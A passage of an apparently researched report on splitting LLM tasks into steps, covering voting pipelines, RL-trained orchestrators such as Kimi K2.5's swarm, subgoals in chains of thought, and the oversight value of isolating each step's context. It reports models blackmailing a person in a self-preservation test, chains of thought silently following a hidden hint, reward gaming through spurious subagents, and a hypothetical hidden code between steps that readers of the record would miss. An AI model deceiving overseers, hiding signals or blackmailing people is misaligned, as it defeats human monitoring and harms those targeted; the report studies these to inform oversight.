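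The method is more useful for work with clear rules but messy input, where you can't write the program. The paper mentions processing tax returns on a national scale as one example. But MAKER counts only votes that match exactly, and votes on that kind of work won't match word for word. The paper suggests using another model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model can also make errors.

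A preliminary version lets the model choose how to split the task. Some calls break a multiplication into two simpler problems and specify how to combine the results, while others vote on the proposals and the answers. With gpt-4.1-mini, this method got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of the six-digit ones, well above the accuracy of a single call. Multiplication also has a known method and a fast exact program, so this is weak evidence about open-ended planning.

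### Why other planning tasks get worse when split

In many tasks, you find out what the steps are as you go. In the river crossing puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat, for example, several crossings may be legal at each point, but most lead to a dead end many moves later. A model call given only the current position can choose one of these crossings, and if most calls make the same choice, voting will select it too.

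The two copies of Gemini that moved disks back and forth had a similar problem. Each proposal was legal, but the copies had no fixed strategy, so one could undo what the other had just done. MAKER's rule prevents this by completely determining the next move.

Splitting also loses information when the state is hard to write down, as Yan argued about coding agents. In a long sequence the loss builds up, because whatever one message leaves out is missing from every later step. If the message includes everything, each step has to read as much text as it would in one long context, and the messages add more. Messages like these limited the performance of the multi-agent systems in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft planning tasks.

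Splitting a long sequential task is most likely to help when a single mistake is fatal, the rule for each step is known, and the state fits in a short message. The most common answer to each step also has to be the right one, or there has to be a reliable way to check answers. If the rule is exact enough for a program to follow, a program is better. If nobody knows the rule yet, one agent that remembers what it has tried will usually do better than many separate calls with no memory of earlier attempts.

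### How far single agents have come

The models in Apple's experiments are now old. METR measures progress on long tasks with a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Apple's main test models, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

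These tasks are closer to real planning than the Tower of Hanoi, because the agent has to work out the steps itself. The gains also came mainly from better models. But METR runs some models in its Triframe scaffold, so a time horizon doesn't always measure what a model can do in one unaided chain of thought.

METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks of that length to tell strong models apart. The "16 hours or more" for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound. The figures also depend on how METR fits them, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January data gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months.

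A 50% success rate is also far below what MAKER was built for. If we make the simplifying assumption that an agent fails at a constant rate as it works, one that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take about 14 minutes or less. A 50% success rate may be enough for a person who can check the result and run the agent again, but it isn't enough for a process in which nobody notices an error until the end. In that kind of process, voting on small steps could still help a much stronger model.

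## Can a model learn when to delegate?

Meyerson and colleagues wrote MAKER's steps by hand, and Anthropic's engineers used a prompt to tell their lead agent how many subagents to start. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to make such choices itself, with delegation as one of its possible actions. At each point, the model can carry on alone, start a subagent with a written brief and some context, or give its final answer. The subagent's report comes back to the model like a web search result. When the run ends, a rule or another model scores the answer, and training makes the choices in successful runs more likely, including the choices to delegate.

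### The run that nobody observes

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys 84 papers and systems and divides learning to orchestrate subagents into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. As of 4 May 2026, Zhang had found no method in the collection that explicitly trains the decision to stop. A reward for the final answer affects stopping, since a run that stops too early tends to get the answer wrong. But a run that reaches the right answer after starting ten unnecessary subagents gets the same reward as one that stopped in time.

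Decisions to start a subagent are harder to evaluate. When a model delegates and then answers correctly, we don't know whether it would also have answered correctly alone. Zhang calls such decisions non-identifiable, meaning that we can't determine from the recorded runs how much the decision contributed. Suppose that from some point in a task, a model succeeds 60% of the time alone and 65% of the time with a subagent. Each run shows only one success or failure, so separating the two rates by two standard errors would take about 750 runs of each kind, all starting from that point.

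Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't collect such runs. It samples several complete attempts at a question, and two attempts that differ in their first delegation usually differ in everything afterwards too. If every decision in an attempt gets the same credit, a useless subagent in a successful run gets as much as the one that found the answer. Zhang calls this credit diffusion. Few of the methods in Zhang's collection attach a training signal to anything smaller than an agent, and only two attach one to individual messages. Zhang chose the collection by hand and doesn't present it as a count of the whole field.

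### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5

Zhang thinks the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is the "agent swarm" of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent from a name and standing instructions, and another that assigns it a task. The subagent works in its own context and returns a single message. The orchestrator also has its own search, browsing and code tools, so it can do the whole task without delegating.

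Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the training procedure treats their reports as observations. Moonshot did this because training the subagents alongside the orchestrator is unstable and a shared reward would give the subagents a very noisy signal. The correctness of the final answer doesn't show which subagents did their parts well.

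The reward for a run has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because without it the model tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But the model can earn this reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. To discourage this, Moonshot added the second term, which rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Trivial subtasks are easy to complete, though, so this term doesn't distinguish useful divisions from useless ones. The last term scores the outcome of the whole task. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, which left only the outcome term.

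Two other choices also favoured delegation, and these were not phased out. Moonshot built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents and downloading large sets of files. It also limited runs by "critical steps", which count only the longest branch of any parallel work. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start four subagents, which take 10, 12, 15 and 20 steps, and one more step to check something itself. The run has $(1 + 20) + 1 = 22$ critical steps but 59 steps in total. Six more subagents that take 20 steps each would raise the total to 179 and leave the critical steps at 22. A single agent would need 57 steps to do the original four subtasks in sequence. The limit therefore favours runs that finish sooner but does not discourage extra compute.

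The orchestrator learned to delegate more during training, and its accuracy rose at the same time. However, it may have kept delegating after the special rewards disappeared because the tasks and the step limit still made working alone a poor choice. So its behaviour doesn't show that delegation gives better answers for the same number of tokens.

### What the swarm gained

On the web-search test BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with the swarm. Most of that gap comes from the single agent's setup, which counted any task that outgrew the model's context as a failure. The single agent scored 74.9% when the software instead discarded the history each time it grew too long and let the agent continue. That leaves the swarm 3.5 points ahead, based on one run of each system.

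On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts from many web pages, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%. It gained the most, from 41.6% to 58.3%, on a test that Moonshot had designed to reward splitting up work. Moonshot didn't match the total compute in any of these comparisons. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could make up to 100 tool calls, so ten subagents could make up to 1,000 calls.

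The time savings are better supported. The swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose. Training with a limit on critical steps should produce this result. However, Moonshot compared the trained swarm with a single agent, not with K2.5 prompted to delegate before this training, so the results don't show how much the training contributed. On SwarmBench, K2.5 saved less time than an orchestrator that ran fewer subagents, so it may have learned to delegate somewhat too readily.

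One of Moonshot's demonstrations shows how hard it is to separate learned delegation from instructions. A user asked K2.5 to make a web page with a timeline from 32 video files containing 24 hours of play from the game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The orchestrator started one subagent per video, collected 32 written analyses, and then started nine more subagents to cut clips. The model's chain of thought refers to an instruction file that tells it to use parallel subagents for large videos, so this way of dividing the work may not have been learned.

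Moonshot's next version, K2.6, raised the swarm's limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps to 300 and 4,000, according to Zhang, who took the figures from the company and did not verify them. It also added a preview feature for coordinating agents from different companies. We can't infer from the higher limits whether the model got better at deciding when a subagent is worth starting.

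### Learning from examples

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the credit problem by imitation. Its orchestrator can only delegate or finish. To delegate, it writes a brief that specifies an instruction, the relevant context, a set of tools and the model that should do the work. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train it to reproduce the briefs in expert examples. They report that this improved results by 11.51% on GAIA, the question set that Starace also used. Without changing the model's weights, they also had another model read records of past runs and edit the orchestrator's prompt, which raised the GAIA score by about 3% and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

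An orchestrator trained this way learns what the expert did, but not whether another choice would have worked better. It also can't learn when to work alone, because it never acts on the environment itself.

### Branching from the same point

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the runs that ordinary training leaves out. Its orchestrator proposes a milestone, plans the subtasks for it and assigns them to fixed executor models, which run independent subtasks in parallel. The orchestrator then uses the results to choose the next milestone or to answer. To train it, the researchers sample several complete runs of a task, return to randomly chosen decisions, and replay the task from there with a different milestone or plan. They can then directly compare alternatives that start from the same history.

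Each decision earns a reward for cost, based on how much cheaper its continuations were than those of its siblings, and another for producing a plan that the software could execute. Its performance reward depends on how many of the $n$ runs that followed it succeeded. If $k$ did, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\; 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\; n-k+1)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision has a higher success rate than one that failed in all $n$ runs. With no successes it is 0.5. One success in two runs gives 0.80 and four in eight give 0.985, because the larger sample is stronger evidence. But eight successes in eight give almost exactly 1, so the reward hardly distinguishes a decision that works half the time from one that always works, at least before the later step that rescales the rewards. Liu and colleagues still found that replacing it with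 the plain success rate cost 1.7 to 3.3 points of performance.

The branching helped more. Training on independent complete runs instead lowered performance by 3.5 to 4.2 points, and the resulting orchestrator used more tokens. Removing the cost reward lowered performance by at most 1.7 points but raised the executors' token use by 24% to 82%, so rewarding only right answers did little to make the model delegate economically.

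These branches compare one way of delegating with another. The orchestrator always hands the work to executors, so the closest it comes to working alone is a plan with a single subtask. A developer could add a branch in which the model works alone, but this would require extra runs at every decision tested.

### Complaints from the subagents

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the subagents provide the training signal. A subagent that lacks a tool it needs or finds its goal ambiguous can pause and ask the orchestrator for a change, giving a summary of its progress and evidence for the request. The orchestrator can then revise the goal, context, tools or budget, and the subagent continues without losing its earlier work.

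In training, the same model that acts as orchestrator reads each request and judges whether an earlier delegation caused the problem. For example, it blames the orchestrator for a vague brief, but not for a user changing their mind halfway through the task. If the delegation was at fault, the model writes a hint about what it should have done. Training then moves the choices the model makes without the hint towards those it would make with the hint in its context. The model also still receives a separate reward for the final outcome.

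Feng and colleagues trained an orchestrator with 9 billion parameters and tested it on GAIA and GAIA2, where the environment changes during the task. For example, a reply to an email may change what the agent has to do.

| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Imitation of expert runs | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward and hints | 77.9% | 49.2% |

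Most of the improvement on GAIA2 came from imitation, and the hints added about 2 points on GAIA and 3 on GAIA2. The hints are also limited in what they can teach, because a subagent can report that its brief was bad but cannot know whether the orchestrator should have done the task itself.

### A planner inside one line of reasoning

Training can also divide the work between two levels of a single reasoning process. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) trains a planner that writes a short description of the next step, including its subgoal, and an executor that writes the reasoning for that step. The two alternate until the problem is solved. The planner is a small add-on to the executor's model. It receives only its own earlier descriptions and short summaries of the executor's work, while the executor receives everything.

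Both levels learn from comparisons between two candidate steps that start from the same point. Xiong and colleagues estimate each candidate's chance of leading to a correct answer by running eight continuations, and keep the pair for training only if the estimates differ enough. If the estimates are 75% and 37.5%, their logarithms differ by about 0.69, which is above the required 0.4, so training favours the first candidate. If they are 75% and 62.5%, the difference is 0.18 and the pair is discarded.

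With Llama-3.1-8B, this system averaged 66.1% over four tests of mathematics, science and logic, compared with 59.1% for a single model trained on the same amount of data with the same kind of step-by-step comparisons. Some of the planner's benefit seems to come during training. When Xiong and colleagues switched off the planner in their trained 1.5-billion-parameter system, its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell only from 86.1% to 84.2%. The models have at most 8 billion parameters, and Xiong and colleagues expect drifting plans to be a bigger problem for small models.

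### Was the single agent given the same budget?

None of these five systems was compared with a single agent given the same total budget. The table shows the most informative comparison for each system, plus a second, independent test of AOrchestra.

| System | Test | Single agent | With delegation or planning | What was and wasn't equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 swarm | BrowseComp | 74.9% | 78.4% | Same model; total compute not matched |
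| AOrchestra, Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA | 49.1% | 80.0% | Same model; cost not matched |
| AOrchestra, run by Feng and colleagues | GAIA | 69.1% | 76.4% | Same model; cost not matched |
| E3-Orch, GPT-5-mini executors | GAIA | 30.6% | 45.7% | Same executors and tools; only the orchestrator was trained |
| Proactive orchestration, Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA2 | 46.9% | 53.9% | Same model; cost reported but not matched |
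| Planner and executor, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of four tests | 59.1% | 66.1% | Same training data; tokens per answer not matched |

The two AOrchestra rows show how much AOrchestra's measured advantage depends on the baseline. In both, the single agent is the ReAct loop, running on the same model. It scored 49.1% in the original paper and 69.1% when Feng and colleagues ran it, and AOrchestra's lead fell from 31 points to 7. With DeepSeek-V3.2 doing the work, AOrchestra led by 21 points in its own paper and trailed by almost 4 in the later one. Both rows test AOrchestra with a prompted orchestrator, before any fine-tuning.

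Liu and colleagues trained their orchestrator by reinforcement learning and left the single agents untrained, so part of its 15-point lead may come from training rather than delegation. Their efficiency measure, performance per token that the executors write, also leaves out the orchestrator's own tokens and everything the executors read.

The best evidence on cost comes from Feng and colleagues. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagent model, their untrained system scored 55.5% on GAIA2 against ReAct's 44.5%, and cost 36% less per task. Because it scored higher for less money, the comparison with ReAct doesn't need a matched budget. But the scores correspond to 71 and 57 tasks out of 128, and the orchestrator was a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the saving to giving each subagent only the tools it needs, so it doesn't have to read descriptions of GAIA2's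 many others. A single agent that loaded tools on demand might save money in the same way, but they did not test one.

### What training chose and what engineers chose

Learned delegation is explicit decomposition by this report's definition, since separate calls handle the parts and a record shows which call did what. But it comes from the same kind of training as end-to-end reasoning, because the model is rewarded for the answer and works out its own way to divide the task. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends partly on what a model does when its training allows both.

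So far, engineers have restricted the model's choice of whether to delegate. AOrchestra and E3-Orch have to delegate, so training can only improve how they do it. K2.5 was free to work alone, and did so until Moonshot rewarded it for starting subagents. Moonshot treats this as a local optimum, in which the model kept to the safer option of working alone because it coordinated subagents poorly at first. That is plausible, since a model that works alone never gets practice at using subagents. But you would also expect the model to work alone if delegation didn't improve accuracy on many of the tasks. To tell the two explanations apart, Moonshot could train one model with the early bonus and one without, on ordinary tasks with a limit on total tokens, and see whether the first still delegates after the bonus ends and scores higher than the second.

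Learned delegation comes closer than a hand-built pipeline to Christiano's requirement of no extra engineering for each domain. The orchestrator that Liu and colleagues trained works on mathematics, simulated household tasks and web research. It also worked with GPT-5-mini executors after training only with Qwen2.5-7B. Its engineers still had to supply the milestones, the list of executors and the rewards, but they didn't have to split each kind of task by hand.

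Freezing the subagents limits how strange the orchestrator's briefs can become, because an ordinary model has to understand them. In the *Wukong* demonstration, a typical brief includes the name of one video file, a description of it and the location for saving the analysis. Training the orchestrator and subagents together would remove that limit.

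## Do long chains of thought contain their own subgoals?

Kimi K2.5 worked alone until Moonshot rewarded it for starting subagents. A model that works alone may still divide a problem, because in its chain of thought it often names one part of the task, works on it and moves to the next. If these parts function like the subtasks in a pipeline, the end-to-end model is decomposing the problem itself, inside one context. Researchers can find sentences that look like subgoals by reading the chain, but to learn whether those sentences affect the answer, they have to change the chain and observe what the model does next.

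### The stages of a DeepSeek-R1 chain

Marjanović and colleagues read R1's chains closely and then used GPT-4o to label the stages in 400 of them, 100 from each of four kinds of task. A typical chain first restates the problem. R1 then breaks the problem into subproblems and reaches an interim answer, a stage they call the bloom cycle. Next come reconstruction cycles, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively", in which R1 revisits some part of the first attempt. The chain ends with a final decision. The bloom cycle is usually the longest, but the number and length of the reconstruction cycles explain most of the difference in chain length between tasks.

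In one example from Marjanović and colleagues, R1 has to count the ways eight people can sit round a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 first treats the three as a single block, which gives 5! × 3! = 720, the right answer. It then fixes Pierre's seat, puts the other two on either side of him, and gets 240. This misses the seatings in which Pierre is at one end of the trio, and counting all three of his positions gives 3 × 240 = 720. By the thirteenth cycle R1 has reached 240 again, and in the twentieth it gets 480. The chain therefore contains several competing ways to split the problem, and R1 goes back to some of them repeatedly, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

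R1 also plans while it works instead of planning first. This structure may not come from reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek also trained R1 to imitate chains that people had filtered and corrected. Qwen3 reasons similarly, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss reasons very differently.

### Longer chains and accuracy

Marjanović and colleagues tested whether the extra cycles help by sampling 50 chains for each of 30 hard competition problems and grouping them by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. The same happened when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. It was always right on smaller numbers and almost always wrong on numbers with more than 12 digits.

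This doesn't establish that longer thinking causes errors. The paper suggests two explanations: R1 may take a wrong turn early and think longer because it keeps looking for a way out, or it may find the right answer and then reject it while checking. Capping the length is a better test of whether the extra text is needed. On school word problems, R1 averaged 1,388 thinking tokens without a cap, and cutting its output by nearly half had little effect on accuracy.

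How much the extra text helps depends on the difficulty of the problem. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey et al., 2025) compared Qwen3-235B with thinking mode on and off. On the easiest school problems, thinking raised accuracy from 97.4% to 100% and average output from 47 words to 320. On harder word problems, it raised accuracy from 74.8% to 91.5% and made the output about nine times as long.

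### Subgoals and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might favour subgoals if they help a model reach right answers. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small models with the same reinforcement learning, and Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy while Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30%.

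From the start, Qwen's chains contained more of four behaviours than Llama's: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on example chains that contained these behaviours and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones. Chains of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the gain came from the behaviours and not from length alone.

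The evidence for subgoals in particular is weaker. When the examples displayed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but reduced subgoal setting and working backwards. Subgoal setting persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking, but no set of examples had subgoals without backtracking. Countdown may also be a poor test of subgoal setting, because a model can try combinations of its few numbers until one works. Gandhi and colleagues expect different behaviours to be useful for different tasks.

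Training also led the model to stop commenting on its checks, though it still made them. Early on, Qwen would write that 8 × 35 is 280 and that this was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on any of them. An analyst who counted phrases about checking would wrongly conclude that checking had declined.

Longer reasoning also seems to help less with finding subgoals than with following them. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. Bigger models and longer chains did better at judging whether an action is possible and what it leads to, but improved little at judging whether a state can be reached or at finding landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan has to meet at some point. Landmarks are unavoidable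 subgoals, so a model that decomposes problems well should be good at finding them. Letting the models record their search in files didn't help either, for seven of the eight models with a working setup.

### Where one sub-thought ends

Researchers divide chains of thought into parts in different ways. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut chains wherever words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" occur. *When2Think* (2026) uses similar markers to separate "thoughts", each made up of several steps, and describes the markers as heuristic. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro make the cuts and required each piece to be self-contained and complete, and to contain an answer.

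The last requirement excludes most subgoals. For example, converting a number to decimal as a step toward another quantity produces no candidate answer, so it could never be a separate piece. Zhang and colleagues' pieces are successive attempts at the whole question, which suits their purpose of finding out why models overthink. In two common patterns, a model may find the right answer early but keep exploring alternatives, or settle on it only near the end.

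The cuts can be useful even if they don't mark real subtasks. Hammoud and colleagues restarted the model from the end of each piece and took the most common final answer. This beat the original chain's answer by up to 13 percentage points on one set of competition problems and 10 on another. But each cut requires another completion, so the fair comparison is a vote over fresh attempts that use the same total number of tokens. The result shows that restarting from different points in a chain leads to different answers, which would also happen if the cuts were arbitrary.

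### Three ways to measure a sentence's influence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the influence of every sentence in a chain of thought, which avoided having to decide where subtasks begin. The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained to imitate R1, on ten problems from the MATH collection that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. It took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem, 20 in all, averaging 144 sentences each. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, or expressing doubt (including backtracking).

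**Resampling.** To measure the influence of a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues keep the chain up to that sentence and have the model continue 100 times, so that it writes something else in that position. They discard continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the old one. They also run 100 continuations that keep the sentence. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

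$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% of the time without it. The sentence's importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58. If the model is right 80% of the time either way, its importance is zero.

An older method of measuring a sentence's influence interrupts the model after that sentence and makes it answer immediately. This favours calculations, because they bring the chain closer to an answer, even when an earlier plan made them inevitable. In one problem, the model has to count the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666. It first assumes that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to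 decimal instead, and its chance of eventually being right jumps. An immediate answer at that point would still be wrong, so the older method misses the sentence's influence. Under resampling, sentences that planned or expressed doubt had more influence than those that recalled facts or calculated.

**Attention between sentences.** As a language model writes, components called attention heads assign weights that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over sentences to find "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads mostly attended to sentences that expressed planning, doubt or self-checking. When the researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% if they chose receiver heads and to 37.3% if they chose other heads in the same layers. When they switched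 off 256, the gap was only four points. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets, which confounds this measure.

**Blocking attention.** The last method prevents all later text from attending to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. This shows which sentences depend directly on which others. In the binary problem, the model's decision to recheck the 20-bit answer affects the later sentence where it notices a conflict with 19, and both affect its final resolution that "leading zeros are not counted".

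The model seems to divide the problem into parts. It sets up a conversion to decimal, gets 419,430, works out that the number needs 19 bits, and reconciles the two answers. In another chain, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence that starts on the 4s by 39 percentage points, so one plan led to a smaller one.

However, the three methods agree only loosely. The blocking and resampling maps have an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that never occurs in ordinary use. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling and attention analyses on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and again found that sentences that plan or express doubt stand out. Like the first model, it was trained to imitate R1, so neither test covers a model whose own training rewarded only outcomes.

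### Plans that come back and steps that do nothing

If a sentence is removed but its idea returns later in the chain, resampling underestimates the idea's influence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the chain. It tested four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair. Statements of self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed the person. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. Simple resampling had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence. A plan that keeps coming back probably depends on the whole situation in the prompt, with the written sentence just one expression of the plan.

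Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, found many steps with almost no effect. They slightly change the numbers in one step and measure how much this changes the model's confidence in its original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right)$$

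If confidence changes by 2 points in one case and 10 in the other, the score is the average, 0.06. On MATH, about 35% of Kimi K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Some of these were correct self-checks that the model ignored. A 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps in its chains was deleted.

These figures probably overstate how much of a chain is decorative. Zhao and colleagues measure confidence by making the model answer immediately, the same method that missed sentence 13 in the binary problem. A plan can determine the next 30 sentences without affecting the immediate answer. Changing numbers is also a better test of a calculation than of a sentence such as "let me convert this to decimal". Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, so both studies could be right if plans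 matter and much of the arithmetic is redundant.

### Written and enforced subgoals

In a pipeline, code enforces the division into subtasks, because a call that receives only the names and descriptions of a trial's arms can't work on anything else. In a Lean sketch, each gap can be filled only by a proof of its stated claim. A chain of thought has no such mechanism. Every later sentence can draw on every earlier one, the model can announce one subgoal and pursue another, and an analyst decides where each part begins and ends.

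Early in its training, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 often wrote proofs that departed from its own plans. DeepSeek temporarily used a reward to enforce the written plan, which was possible because a program could compare the plan with the proof. Ordinary reasoning rarely has a structure that a program can check so easily.

Shared context also has advantages. The model found its mistake in the binary problem because the 20-bit and 19-bit answers were in the same context. If separate calls had produced them, someone would have had to arrange a comparison. But a model doesn't always use what is in its context. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems and then repeat the fact. When R1 had chosen a fact, it recalled it nearly 85% of the time.

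Shared context also allows influences that no subgoal mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and picked chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of each chain to a copy of the question without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. Each sentence was slightly biased towards that answer, but none was wrong enough for the model to reject, which is a problem for oversight that relies on reading chains of thought.

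### What would count as internal decomposition

One way to test whether a written subgoal guides the work is to change it and see whether the work changes too. At sentence 13 of the binary problem, for example, the model could instead plan to convert each digit separately, which gives three bits for the leading 6 and four for each of the other digits, or 19 in total. If the model computes 419,430 anyway, rather than carrying out that plan, the written subgoal did not affect the calculation. The model should write the alternative subgoal itself, because Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had much smaller effects than ones the model had produced in the same context. A model that ignores an inserted subgoal may therefore still follow its own.

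A model can follow a plan without dividing the problem into subtasks. A real subtask should also be solvable on its own, with only its result passed on. To test this, researchers could give a fresh call only the subgoal and its stated inputs, put only the result back into the chain, and delete the working. The conversion of 66666 to decimal would probably pass, because the next step needs only the number 419,430. R1's seating problem probably would not, because the totals 720 and 240 alone don't show which method miscounted. None of Bogdan and colleagues' three methods tests this, since they measure whether one sentence depends on another but not whether a short summary could replace the working.

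A model might also have subgoals that it never writes down. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their models' internal activations to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time, while the models' own written judgements were right 50%. The classifier may have extracted information that the models never use, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that they have a hidden plan. To show that, researchers would have to identify an unwritten subgoal in the activations, alter it, and see whether the later steps change accordingly.

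## What does isolating each step's context do for safety?

An overseer who reads a model's chain of thought won't find a subgoal that the model never wrote down. Within one context, the model can reach a conclusion while processing token 500, leave it unwritten, and still use it at token 15,000, because its attention heads can read the internal states it computed earlier. A fresh call has no access to those states, only to the text that other steps pass to it.

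Ought wanted readable reasoning to be complete and causally responsible for the conclusion, and it relied on context isolation for both. An isolated step has no information about the task except its inputs, so those inputs include everything about the task that it could have used and are causally responsible for its output.

### How much a short message can carry

Suppose that a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each token is one choice out of 100,000, so it carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A 50-token message and a 20,000-token chain of thought therefore carry at most

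$$50 \times 16.6 = 830 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 20{,}000 \times 16.6 = 332{,}000 \text{ bits.}$$

Both figures are ceilings. Ordinary prose carries far less, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense.

Tran and Kiela used the data processing inequality to argue that agents lose information when they write messages to one another. That loss is useful to an overseer because the information and plans in one call can affect the next call only through the 830 bits in a 50-token message. The overseer can read that message in a few seconds, while 20,000 tokens would take about an hour.

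Isolation reduces the number of things that could have caused any one output, though it doesn't necessarily shorten the record, since a pipeline that sends 400 such messages has the same total capacity as the long chain. If a step gives a strange answer, the overseer can change its one input, run the step again, and see whether the answer changes. In a single chain, the overseer would have to work out which of thousands of earlier tokens mattered.

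But 830 bits is still enough for some kinds of misbehaviour, since telling the next step which of four answers to favour takes only two. The limit is more reassuring when the task needs very little information. In MAKER's puzzle, 20 disks on three pegs have $3^{20}$ possible arrangements, which take about 32 bits to specify. Ordinary code extracts the position from each answer before passing it on, so a step has almost no freedom to signal something else through its wording.

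### What the inputs don't account for

The record of a step's context is complete only for information specific to that run, because the step's output also depends on the model's weights. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has about 1.1 trillion bits of weights, and every step has access to all of them. If the azithromycin trial was in the training data of the model in the placebo pipeline, the model could have recognised the trial from the descriptions of the arms alone and answered from memory, and the record would not show this. Copies of the same model may also behave alike without exchanging messages, because they share weights.

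Isolation doesn't make the reasoning within a step honest either. A step with 5,000 tokens of reasoning has the same problems as any other chain of thought of that length.

Training steps on the final outcome can cause the messages between them to stop meaning what they appear to mean. In its 2022 essay, Ought conceded that developers can almost always improve a system on any one metric with this kind of training. Suppose a developer rewards two steps together whenever the final answer is right. The first step might learn to write "list the arms" when its input suggests a placebo and "name the arms" when it doesn't, while the second learns to respond to the difference. Both would earn more reward, and someone reading the record would see only an ordinary question. Such a code is harder to develop if the receiving model is frozen, like Moonshot's subagents.

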